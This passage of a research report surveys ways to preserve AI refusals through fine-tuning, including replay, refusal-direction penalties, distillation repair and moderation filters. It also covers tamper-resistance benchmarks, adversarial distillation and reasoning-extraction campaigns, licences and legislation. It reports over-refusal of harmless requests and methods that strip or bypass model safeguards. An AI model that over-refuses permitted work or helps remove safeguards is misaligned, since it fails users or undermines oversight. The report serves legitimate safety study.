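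Training on harmless requests worded like attacks helps a model distinguish them from harmful ones. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026), adding one such harmless request for every harmful one cut an 8B model's refusals of these harmless requests from 74–84% to 30–51%, but its compliance with harmful requests rose from 2–3% to 5–8%. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found diminishing gains from adding more safety data, and in *DataRx* (2026) a larger share of safety data sometimes increased compliance with harmful requests.

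### Scoring examples by risk

A developer could also remove the harmless examples that do the most damage. Wang and colleagues built a risk score from the danger and safety directions they had found in a model's weights. For each example $z$, they calculate the change $\Delta W_m$ that one training step would make to each adapted matrix $m$. They scale this change to length 1, measure how much further it points in the danger direction than in the safety direction, and add up the results:

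$$\text{risk}(z) = \sum_m \left\langle \frac{\Delta W_m(z)}{\lVert \Delta W_m(z) \rVert},\; \hat{V}_{\text{danger},m} - \hat{V}_{\text{safety},m} \right\rangle$$

Without the scaling, short answers get high scores even when they do little harm.

To test the score, they used it to rank examples from Dolly, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of five groups of 1,000. Harmful compliance was 71.3% after training on the riskiest group, and 29.5%, 10.2%, 7.3% and 2.6% after training on the successively safer ones. It fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 combinations of model, dataset and danger direction. Scores calculated on the 8B model also worked for Qwen3-32B, where harmful compliance ranged from 28.9% to 2.0%. They worked less well for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is from another model family, and even the group ranked safest led to 28% harmful compliance.

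The method requires the developer to first train a harmful copy of the model, and it only ranks the data. Wang and colleagues leave combining the scores with a training method to later work. A developer who drops the riskiest examples may also lose some that the task needs.

### Smaller steps and smaller changes

Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate and more examples per step weakens refusals less and requires no extra resources. In the Alpaca experiments by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat's harmful compliance reached 16.1% with a learning rate of 0.00002 and 128 examples per step, but 46.4% with a rate of 0.00005 and 16 examples per step. More passes through the data did not increase harmful compliance, which for GPT-3.5 Turbo was lower after five passes (23.0%) than after one.

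LoRA preserved more refusals than full fine-tuning in the comparisons by Cao and colleagues, though possibly because the models learned less. LoRA also lets a developer weaken the change after training by multiplying the added weights by a number below 1. At a quarter of full strength, flagged Korean answers from Tiny Aya rose by 4.0 points instead of 12.7, with no detectable loss in the task score. But full-strength fine-tuning had lowered that score, so the experiment can't show how much of a useful new skill would remain.

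### Rehearsing refusals during training

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, treated lost refusals as a case of catastrophic forgetting and tried six methods developed to prevent it. The one they recommend is dark experience replay, or DER. Before fine-tuning, the developer stores some harmful requests with their refusals, along with the logits $z$ that the aligned model produces for them. At each training step, the software draws some new examples and some stored ones. It then updates the weights to lower this loss:

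$$L_{\text{DER}} = L_{\text{FT}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,z)} \lVert f_\theta(x) - z \rVert^2$$

Here $f_\theta(x)$ is the current logits, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. Simple mixing trains the model only on the words of each refusal, while DER also trains it to match the original logits for all the alternatives.

The researchers trained the base model LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on either 5,000 school mathematics problems or 10,000 programming tasks. The number of stored examples was 5% of the number of new ones. The table gives the percentages of harmful requests the model complied with and of tasks it solved.

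| Method | Harmful compliance after mathematics | Mathematics solved | Harmful compliance after programming | Programs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 24.8 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

A-GEM removes the part of each update that would make the stored refusals less likely. LwF keeps the model's final internal states on the new data close to those of the aligned model, without storing examples. EWC penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety, as measured by Fisher information.

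The 66% after ordinary fine-tuning is surprising, since fine-tuning on the same mathematics dataset, GSM8K, rarely weakened refusals in the released models that Cao and colleagues tested. LLaMA2-7B had received only one short round of safety training here, so it probably lost its refusals more easily. The improvement could be much smaller in a commercial chat model.

DER also limited harmful compliance when a tenth of the mathematics examples were openly harmful. The rate was 2.3%, compared with 76.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 5.8% with simple mixing. However, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful, up from 1.3%. On the same task, DER cut harmful compliance from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% in Gemma-2-2B. Mistral's mathematics score fell by 1.6 points and Gemma's rose by 2.2. Storing 50 examples instead of 250 raised LLaMA's harmful compliance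 to only 3.5%.

LwF caused only 3.0% unnecessary refusals, but harmful compliance rose to 55.6% when a fifth of the data was harmful. Its results with a tenth of the data harmful need checking, because the compliance rates in the paper's main tables are identical to those for clean data in all three tasks.

### Protecting the directions that carry refusal

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect the model's internal states instead of its answers. They first find a few directions in the aligned model's hidden states that are associated with refusing. They then freeze the model and add small trainable modules that edit the hidden states at certain layers. At each training step, the software measures how far each edit $\delta$ moves along the refusal directions and adds a penalty to the task loss:

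$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\, \lVert P_\ell\, \delta_\ell \rVert^2$$

$P_\ell$ keeps only the part of the edit that lies along the refusal directions in layer $\ell$. If refusal used only the first of two numbers in a hidden state, an edit of (0.3, 0.4) would add 0.09$\lambda$ to the loss. The change of 0.4 in the second number would add nothing, so fine-tuning can still use that number to learn the task.

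The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on three harmless datasets. Harmful compliance is on AdvBench, and all figures are in percent.

| Training data | Harmful compliance, LoRA | Harmful compliance, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.0 | 3.5 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| MedQA | 35.0 | 4.0 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| OpenOrca (general instructions) | 37.0 | 4.8 | 82.7 | 80.4 |

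The penalty helps preserve refusals beyond what switching from LoRA to editing hidden states achieves. In another test on the same model, harmful compliance rose from 7% before training to 41% with no penalty and 12% with a moderate one. A stronger penalty kept it at 7%, but task performance fell from 78.1% to 74.9%. The performance loss was also larger after training on ten harmful examples, where RefusalGuard kept harmful compliance at 0.9% but scored 9 points lower than LoRA on GSM8K.

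The comparison with LoRA may make the method look more necessary than it is. When Cao and colleagues trained the same Llama model with LoRA on GSM8K or MedQA, it complied with at most 1.4% of harmful requests. The benchmarks differ, but a gap this large suggests Asif and Amiri trained their LoRA models much more aggressively. Milder settings might have preserved most refusals without any penalty.

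*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) applies a related idea to code-writing models by building the preference for refusing into the training objective.

### Repair after training

A developer who finds that training has weakened a model's refusals can often restore them with a few safety examples, as Guo and colleagues did with ten. The developer should then test the model both with and without the chat template. Tang and Yen found that when a student model learned from a teacher that accepts harm, preference training was much safer than copying answers, though it didn't fully remove the student's tendency to accept harm.

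Preference training does not reliably reduce harmful compliance. *SafeSteer* reports that training on an equal mix of helpfulness and safety preferences lowered average harmful compliance from 2.9% to 1.7% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but raised it from 4.6% to 8.9% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 3.8% to 15.8% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

SafeSteer itself uses on-policy distillation, with a teacher made from the model it is meant to improve:

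1. The developer compares the model's internal states on 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests to find a refusal direction. Adding this direction at one layer produces a teacher that refuses almost everything.
2. The teacher answers the harmless requests. At each of the first five to seven tokens, the software lists the tokens that the teacher favours most strongly compared with the original model. The 50 tokens that appear most often across these lists become the safety tokens, such as "Sorry" and "illegal".
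3. The student, which starts as a copy of the original model, writes eight answers to each of 100 harmful requests. Training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, but the loss counts only the safety tokens:

$$L = \sum_{v \in S} p_S(v) \log \frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

$S$ under the sum is the set of 50 safety tokens, and $p_S$ and $p_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. Because the loss ignores all other tokens, the student can learn to refuse without copying the teacher's refusals of harmless requests. The table gives averages, in percent, over seven safety benchmarks and five tests of general ability.

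| Model | Harmful compliance before | After | General ability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 2.9 | 0.9 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.6 | 1.5 | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.3 | 4.1 | 63.6 | 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8 | 3.5 | 63.6 | 63.2 |

The gains were clear for the Qwen models and small for the Llama models. All four were released chat models with their refusals largely intact, so these results don't show whether SafeSteer can repair a model that fine-tuning has damaged. The method needs a working refusal direction, which a damaged model may not have. A developer could try taking the direction from the model as it was before fine-tuning.

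The result is also sensitive to the choice of safety tokens. When the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rather than the teacher, wrote the answers in step 2, the list of safety tokens consisted mostly of line breaks. After training on that list, the model complied with 75% of JailbreakBench requests, up from 1%.

### A separate moderation model

A developer can also leave the weakened model unchanged and use a moderation model as a filter around it. This doesn't reduce the model's own task accuracy, but every message has to pass through a second model. Nikkumbh and colleagues used the moderation model Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, which has more weights than the Tiny Aya model it was checking.

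Moderation models are also less accurate in some languages. Qwen3Guard matched at least 80% of the researchers' labels in English, Korean and Chinese, but not in Swahili. Three other moderation models matched 18 to 22 of 30 labels in Korean, and one of them, PolyGuard, matched 11 of 30 in English.

Fine-tuning the main model can change how often the filter blocks harmless answers. The filter Qwen3Guard flagged 5.6% of Tiny Aya's answers to harmless Korean requests before fine-tuning and about 11% afterwards. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the requests were written to look harmful and nobody read the answers. Qwen3Guard also flagged 45 of the 52 answers that one Korean reader considered unsafe, and 36 of the 39 that another did. The true share of unsafe answers it catches is probably lower, because the sample favoured requests where fine-tuning had changed the filter's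 result.

### Tamper-resistant training

None of these methods constrains someone who has the weights and wants to remove the refusals. Tamper-resistant training, applied before a model is released, tries to make its safeguards hard to remove. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with such defences, against nine kinds of modification. They could make every model much more harmful while keeping most of its general ability. They also applied seven published defences, and none reliably prevented tampering. TAR, one of the few that offered some resistance, made its model much worse at general-knowledge questions even before any attack.

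Developers often report that these defences withstand thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues cite independent tests in which the best survive only several hundred steps. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that many fail within dozens of steps, and that training against a wider range of attacks might help.

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining data has looked more promising, although it protects against misuse of that knowledge without preserving refusals. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far. In its own experiments with protein models, relearning the missing material took more resources in larger models.

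*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes this. It argues that the resistance found in *Deep Ignorance* came from how the weights represented the model, and it reproduced the effect in an unfiltered model with little compute by changing that representation. Two models can give identical outputs and still learn at different speeds. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. Its output is the same with $a = b = 1$ as with $a = 10$ and $b = 0.1$, but a training step changes the product by an amount proportional to $a^2 + b^2$, which is about 50 times larger in the second case. An attacker who can choose a faster-learning representation may therefore need much less training than the original tests suggested.

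A newer method, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), actively suppresses knowledge during pretraining. It alternates ordinary training on filtered text with steps that make the model worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous material. A model with one billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model protected by filtering alone. The objection about representation could apply here too, because *DETER* also measures resistance by how much fine-tuning is needed to overcome it.

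## Who may fine-tune or distil, and who can stop it

No published training method reliably stops people who have a model's weights from changing them, so makers also rely on licences, contracts and control of access. Their control depends mainly on where the weights are stored.

| Arrangement | What the developer holds | What the maker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | A complete copy | Enforce the licence in court, or tighten it for the next release |
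| Fine-tuning on the maker's service | Permission to use a model on the maker's computers | Screen the data, raise the price, retire the model or close the account |
| Distillation from a closed model | The answers collected so far | Cut off further answers, hide the reasoning behind them or sue for breach of contract |

### Licences on downloaded weights

The most permissive licences impose few conditions. DeepSeek released R1 under MIT, a short software licence that lets anyone "deal in the Software without restriction" as long as copies keep the licence and copyright notice. DeepSeek's page for the model also expressly allows "distillation for training other LLMs". Perplexity therefore needed no further permission to remove R1's censorship, and DeepSeek could not stop it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which is similarly broad and is expressly "perpetual" and "irrevocable".

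Meta's licence for Llama 3.3 gives it more control. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask for separate permission. Anyone who uses the model or its outputs to "create, train, fine tune, or otherwise improve" another model, and then distributes that model, must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name. Meta can end the licence of a developer who breaks the terms, and the developer must then "delete and cease use of" the materials. But Meta can't remotely delete a copy on somebody else's computer, so it would have to discover the breach and then persuade a court with jurisdiction over the developer.

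Licence terms also differ between releases. Meta's licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 barred developers from using the models' outputs to improve any other large language model. Meta dropped that ban with Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but the older weights stayed under their original terms.

A distilled model can fall under more than one licence. DeepSeek's Qwen students started from models under Apache 2.0, and its Llama students from models under Meta's licences, so R1's own licence doesn't settle what a developer may do with them. (DeepSeek called the largest one DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, with "Llama" near the end.)

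### Fine-tuning on the maker's computers

With a hosted service, the customer uploads examples, and the maker trains the model and keeps the new weights. The maker can therefore inspect the data, but a filter won't stop harmless data, such as Alpaca, from weakening refusals.

Customers can use a model they fine-tuned through a provider's service only as long as the provider hosts it. When OpenAI retired its original GPT-3 models in January 2024, customers who had fine-tuned them had to train replacements on newer models. Customers need to test any replacement afresh, because the same data can have very different effects on a different model. They also can't inspect the weights, so they can't run probes, read activation differences or compare intermediate versions. A hospital or public agency's main protection against a sudden change is keeping its own training data and test questions.

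### Terms on a closed model's answers

Customers can distil a closed model from its answers, without its weights, but the makers' terms restrict how they may use those answers. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to use its services "to train competing AI models" unless Anthropic approves.

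The word "compete" is ambiguous. A company that trains a general assistant on ChatGPT's answers and sells it is plainly at risk of breaching the terms. A hospital that trains a small model to sort its own letters probably isn't, and OpenAI's 2023 business terms explicitly exempted classifiers that customers keep in-house. Many useful local models fall between these cases, so their developers need written permission or a teacher model with a permissive licence.

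These terms are also contracts that bind the people who accept them. Someone who finds a million ChatGPT answers on a public website may never have accepted the terms. Both companies' terms let customers own the answers they receive, which makes it harder to treat the answers as stolen property.

American law offers the makers limited help beyond the contract. 虎嗅网's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, explains two of the gaps. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers unauthorised access to computers, but prosecutors have trouble reaching suspects abroad. Under trade secret law, the maker would have to show that particular outputs gave the rival model particular abilities, which is difficult when training has mixed those outputs with other data.

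### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It attributed the campaigns to the companies "with high confidence", citing network addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other firms.

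The numbers grew in September, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies. The table gives the counts from both reports. The September report also named SenseTime and MiniMax but gave no counts for them.

| Company | Anthropic's report | Period | Exchanges, more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not given | 3.4 million |
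| MiniMax | February | Not given | 13 million |
| Alibaba | September | May to July 2026 | 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July 2026 | 23 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July 2026 | 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | September | 17 days in June and July 2026 | 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April 2026 | 400,000 |

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek produced some of these exchanges by passing some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling them, then showing them Claude's answers. If so, a developer who collected answers from Kimi, Moonshot's model, may have unknowingly trained a student model on Claude's answers. The requests contained company documents and passwords, which their owners hadn't agreed to share with an American firm.

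Anthropic says it observed DeepSeek requesting "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and thinks DeepSeek wanted them to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. If so, an American teacher model supplied text for Chinese censorship. This is quite possible, because a student model learns from the answers its developer requests, however the teacher usually behaves.

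In September 2026, three US security agencies issued a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and described distillation as the "core" of their development strategy. They also judged that the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but R1 came out in January 2025, before any of those three. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the advisory dates this activity to no later than mid-2025, before GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had released for anyone to download under a licence that permits distillation.

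On 30 September, OpenAI described a campaign by a group of users to extract protected reasoning from its models. Protected reasoning is the record a model keeps while it works on a task, which OpenAI doesn't show to customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as the systematic and unauthorised use of a model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. The number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working for Moonshot, but published no technical evidence for this and declined to say more "for security reasons".

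The accused companies have left much of this unanswered. Johnson asked Moonshot for comment, but the article contains no reply. DeepSeek did respond to an older accusation, that it had built R1 by copying OpenAI's models, but that response doesn't address the later claims about Claude. In the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek stated that it had not deliberately included text from OpenAI's models in the final phase of pretraining, but acknowledged that web pages in its data contained many answers written by those models.

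### How much the harvested text is worth

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to what the companies gained. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used most of its roughly 3 million exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up data it had already collected, and that other companies had Claude grade answers or write practice tasks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, notes that the result also depends on how much computing power the student model's developer has.

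The counts can be compared with known training sets. DeepSeek trained its six distilled R1 models on 804,745 examples, about five times the number of exchanges in Anthropic's first count for DeepSeek. That number looks too small to have shaped a whole frontier model, but 150,000 well-chosen examples could improve its reasoning, since s1-32B learned from only 1,000. Alibaba's total is much larger, at 151 million exchanges. If each were as long as one of DeepSeek's examples, about 5,300 tokens, the total would be some 800 billion tokens. That is an enormous amount for post-training, but only about 2% of the 36 trillion tokens on which Alibaba pretrained Qwen3.

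Researchers have doubted for some time that a company can match the leading models by copying them. Gudibande and colleagues concluded in 2023 that open developers would gain more from better base models than from imitating ChatGPT. The later success of reasoning distillation weakens their argument but does not refute it, because DeepSeek's student models also needed capable models to start from.

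The agencies' word "core" therefore seems too strong for the published evidence. Distillation could save a company a great deal of time in post-training, but to show that it matters more than pretraining, someone would have to compare similar models trained with and without the harvested text. The agencies instead infer their conclusion from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

A separate dispute concerns what counts as wrongdoing. American companies routinely distil their own models, and Fortune (2026) raised the question of where industry standard practice begins. Anthropic draws the line at authorisation. It calls distillation a legitimate method but objects to covert, large-scale copying, usually through fraud. This test is workable for fake accounts and stolen payment cards, but it gives less guidance about a small company that pays for its account and breaks one clause in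 the terms.

### Whether distilled models lose their safeguards

Over the year, Anthropic's safety argument has shifted from what training passes on to what companies did before releasing distilled models. In February it wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September that the safeguards "do not transfer". In October, its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed instead that companies had in practice released such models "without proportionally robust safeguards".

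Filters and identity checks certainly don't transfer, because they run outside the model. For refusals, the February wording fits the experiments well. A teacher's answers on harmless subjects contain few refusals, and the alleged campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning. Training on such answers can also weaken the student's existing refusals.

The claim that safeguards "do not transfer" is stronger than the measurements support. Models distilled from R1 still refused many risky questions, though R1 may not be the reason. In Tang and Yen's experiment, distillation from an ordinary Qwen teacher made the students more reluctant to accept harm. Neither result shows that Claude's safeguards would survive distillation, but they make a blanket claim doubtful. The most direct test would be how often the models produced by the alleged campaigns comply with harmful requests,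 but Anthropic doesn't report those rates.

A company can also train a student model to refuse requests after distillation. Chinese developers evidently know how, since their models refuse many political requests. If those models answer questions about weapons or hacking, the developers' priorities are at least as likely a cause as distillation.

Anthropic adds that a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the harvested text hardly mentions them. This is plausible because distillation transfers reasoning more easily than facts. But the report gives no figures, and a student model that reasons better would still need the relevant knowledge from its own pretraining.

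A teacher model's refusals can keep its abilities from being copied, even if the student never learns to refuse. A refusal gives the distiller nothing useful to copy, so the distiller may turn to a competitor's model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu wanted to copy Claude Fable's cyber skills, gave up because that model's safeguards degraded the results, and turned to models with weaker safeguards.

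Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in this dispute because they sell access to models that compete with cheap Chinese ones. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for continued controls on advanced chip exports to China. That doesn't make Anthropic's safety claims false, but independent tests of the accused companies' models would be better evidence than either side's statements.

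### Hiding the reasoning

Most of the new defences protect the model's reasoning. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports an experiment that shows why. A student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 8.6 points lower, at 71.8%. The article gives no score for the student before distillation, so it doesn't show how much the summaries themselves contributed.

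Anthropic now summarises Claude's reasoning, stops new accounts from editing the earlier conversation that the reasoning depends on, and uses classifiers to block extraction attempts. It limits accounts that keep trying and has banned tens of thousands. In October it reported that distillers were harvesting 90% to 99% less data. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying it measured "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", so the figure doesn't show an equal fall in ordinary answers, which are also useful training data. Anthropic calls the evidence early, and it can count only the extraction it detects.

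OpenAI reports a similar improvement. In its internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI already knew about these attacks, and determined outsiders may find others.

Paying customers bear some of the burden. O'Shei objects that they pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, since the reasoning is often the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. The reasoning isn't always a reliable sign, but a summary gives customers even less to check. 许 reports that Anthropic's changes also forced some developers to update their software. The classifiers wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests, but that could still mean hundreds of mistakes a day for a service handling a million requests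 daily. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for blocked requests. The company also gave up income from paid traffic amounting to trillions of tokens.

The security agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers, so that the collected text is less useful. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation could receive slightly worse answers without any warning. An outright block would be much safer for a developer building a medical model under an approved agreement.

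### The American bill

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would let the US government use export controls and sanctions against foreign organisations that distil American models without permission. It had not become law by mid-November 2026, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. News reports disagree about how far it had got by July. On 10 July, 虎嗅网 reported that the House of Representatives had passed the bill. On 29 July, the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) said only that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it without objection. The Taiwanese report is probably right, since it is later and more specific.

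Critics object that the bill relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. These are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time, so a company could affect who faces federal sanctions by rewriting its terms. Critics also object that the bill provides for a public list of offenders with weak requirements for evidence, so the government might rely on what AI companies report about their rivals. They want the law to apply only to cases that involve both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, to require a published summary of the evidence against each listed organisation, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research.

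The narrower definition would matter a lot to small developers outside the United States. Under a test based on terms of service, a local company that trained an assistant on a few thousand ChatGPT answers could fall into the same category as Alibaba. Even supporters blur the distinction. Hansen defines all distillation as using false accounts, though most researchers who use distillation would not define it that way.

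The government may not need the bill to act. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions over the "theft" of American models, according to International Business Times' *American AI Companies Have Accused Chinese Counterparts Of Stealing* (2026).

### China's export controls

China also restricts some exports of AI technology. In 2020 it added personalised recommendation technology, which can choose the videos an app shows each user, to its catalogue of restricted exports. Companies need a government licence to export restricted technologies.

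Export controls can't recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded, so a developer who has built on a published Qwen or DeepSeek model keeps a working copy. Access to the next version is less certain, because its maker might not publish the weights, or the Chinese government could restrict their export.

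## What local model builders control and what they inherit

A hospital, company or government that wants a model suited to its needs can prompt a hosted model, fine-tune open weights, distil a teacher into a student of its choice, or train a model from scratch. The choice determines how much it controls and how much it inherits from another developer.

### Four ways to get a local model

The table shows who decides what under each option. The "builder" is the hospital, company or government.

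| | Prompt a hosted model | Fine-tune open weights | Distil into a chosen student | Train from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Maker, plus documents in the prompt | Original maker, plus local data | Student's maker, plus what the teacher's answers show | Builder |
| Refusals | Maker | Original maker, until training weakens or restores them | Student's maker at first, then the training data | Builder |
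| Values | Maker, adjusted by a system prompt | Original maker, until training changes them | Both makers, in proportions that are hard to predict | Builder, along with the authors of the training text |
| Updates | Maker | Builder | Builder | Builder |
| Main cost | Fees for each use | Training, testing and running the model | The same, plus the teacher's answers | Data, staff and millions of processor-hours |

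Prompting suits facts that change often. A hospital that revises its dosing rules can put the new page in the prompt the same day, but the model's maker still decides when to replace it. With open weights, the hospital can keep the same model for as long as it likes, but it has to repeat the training to move to a better one.

If the hospital uses distillation, it has two models to investigate instead of one, because the finished model can inherit behaviour from both the teacher and the model it started from. Even training from scratch doesn't give complete control, because web text now contains many answers written by other companies' models.

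Adapting an existing model costs far less than training one from scratch. In September 2026, AI Singapore, a national programme, used roughly 8,700 processor-hours to adapt a model with 120 billion weights. Switzerland's Apertus, which has 70 billion weights, took about 6 million processor-hours to train from scratch. At an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour, the adaptation would cost about $26,000 and the training about $18 million. Neither figure includes staff, data or failed experiments.

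### SEA-LION and its changing foundations

AI Singapore has built its SEA-LION models, which serve Southeast Asian languages, on several companies' models. TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) reported a move to Qwen3-32B, but the programme has not relied on Qwen alone. Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore* describes versions built on Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, and the latest release builds on Nemotron 3, from the American chipmaker Nvidia.

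Each version inherits far more than it adds. According to TechNode, the Qwen version was trained on an extra 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, equal to about 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train the original. Alibaba also provided technical support for post-training, while AI Singapore handled the regional data and evaluation (Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Qwen powers AI Singapore latest LLM*).

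Aulia, Dabeer and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-LION-v4.8*, continued pretraining the 120B Nemotron 3 model on 33.5 billion tokens, including regional text, reasoning, code and translations. They then combined supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation from a 550B Nemotron model, and merged the result with Nvidia's own release of the 120B model. The merge may have brought back some of the refusal behaviour of Nvidia's release, but they don't measure its effect separately.

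The 120B model's average score on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in seven regional languages, rose from 49.3 to 63.4. The model kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The 30B version's tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer. Text in these languages therefore fills the model's context window faster and costs more to process.

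SEA-HELM now includes a safety test, and the table gives the 120B model's scores on it. Higher scores are better, and 0 means no better than guessing.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 47.4 | 47.5 |

The changes are uneven, with a large gain in Tamil and losses in Filipino and Indonesian. The test also measures whether a model can identify unsafe or culturally inappropriate text, not whether it refuses to produce it. A model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it, so these scores are weak evidence of how it responds to such requests.

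AI Singapore gave a blunter warning with an earlier release, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*, which it made by logit distillation and merging on top of Qwen3.6-27B. The model's page states that it "has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers to do their own safety training. The model may still have some of Qwen's refusals, but AI Singapore doesn't vouch for them.

### Latam-GPT and the price of local knowledge

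Latam-GPT is a 70B model for Latin America and the Caribbean, coordinated by Chile's national AI centre, CENIA. It is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, according to the project's model card, which is reproduced on a re-uploaded copy of the model (Hugging Face's *StudioRose95/aaaaaaaaaaaaa*). CENIA continued pretraining Llama on about 297 billion tokens covering 20 countries, which it gathered with more than 75 institutions, and then fine-tuned the model to follow instructions.

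Latam-GPT got most of its general knowledge from Meta's base model, which had not been through Meta's safety training. Its refusals must therefore come from CENIA's own examples or from patterns the base model learned from ordinary text. The model card says the fine-tuning was meant to improve instruction-following, conversation and usefulness. It reports no safety scores, and it makes anyone who builds a product with the model responsible for filters, tests and usage rules.

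Latam-GPT's weights came out in June 2026 without benchmark results, so a researcher tested the model independently (vgaraujov, *Local Knowledge at a Price*). On CHOCLO, a test of Latin American culture, Latam-GPT answered 39.5% of questions correctly and Meta's model 37.6%. On a Spanish test of general knowledge and reasoning, Latam-GPT scored 45.8% and Meta's model 61.5%. Latam-GPT also scored 10 points lower than Meta's model on school mathematics in Spanish.

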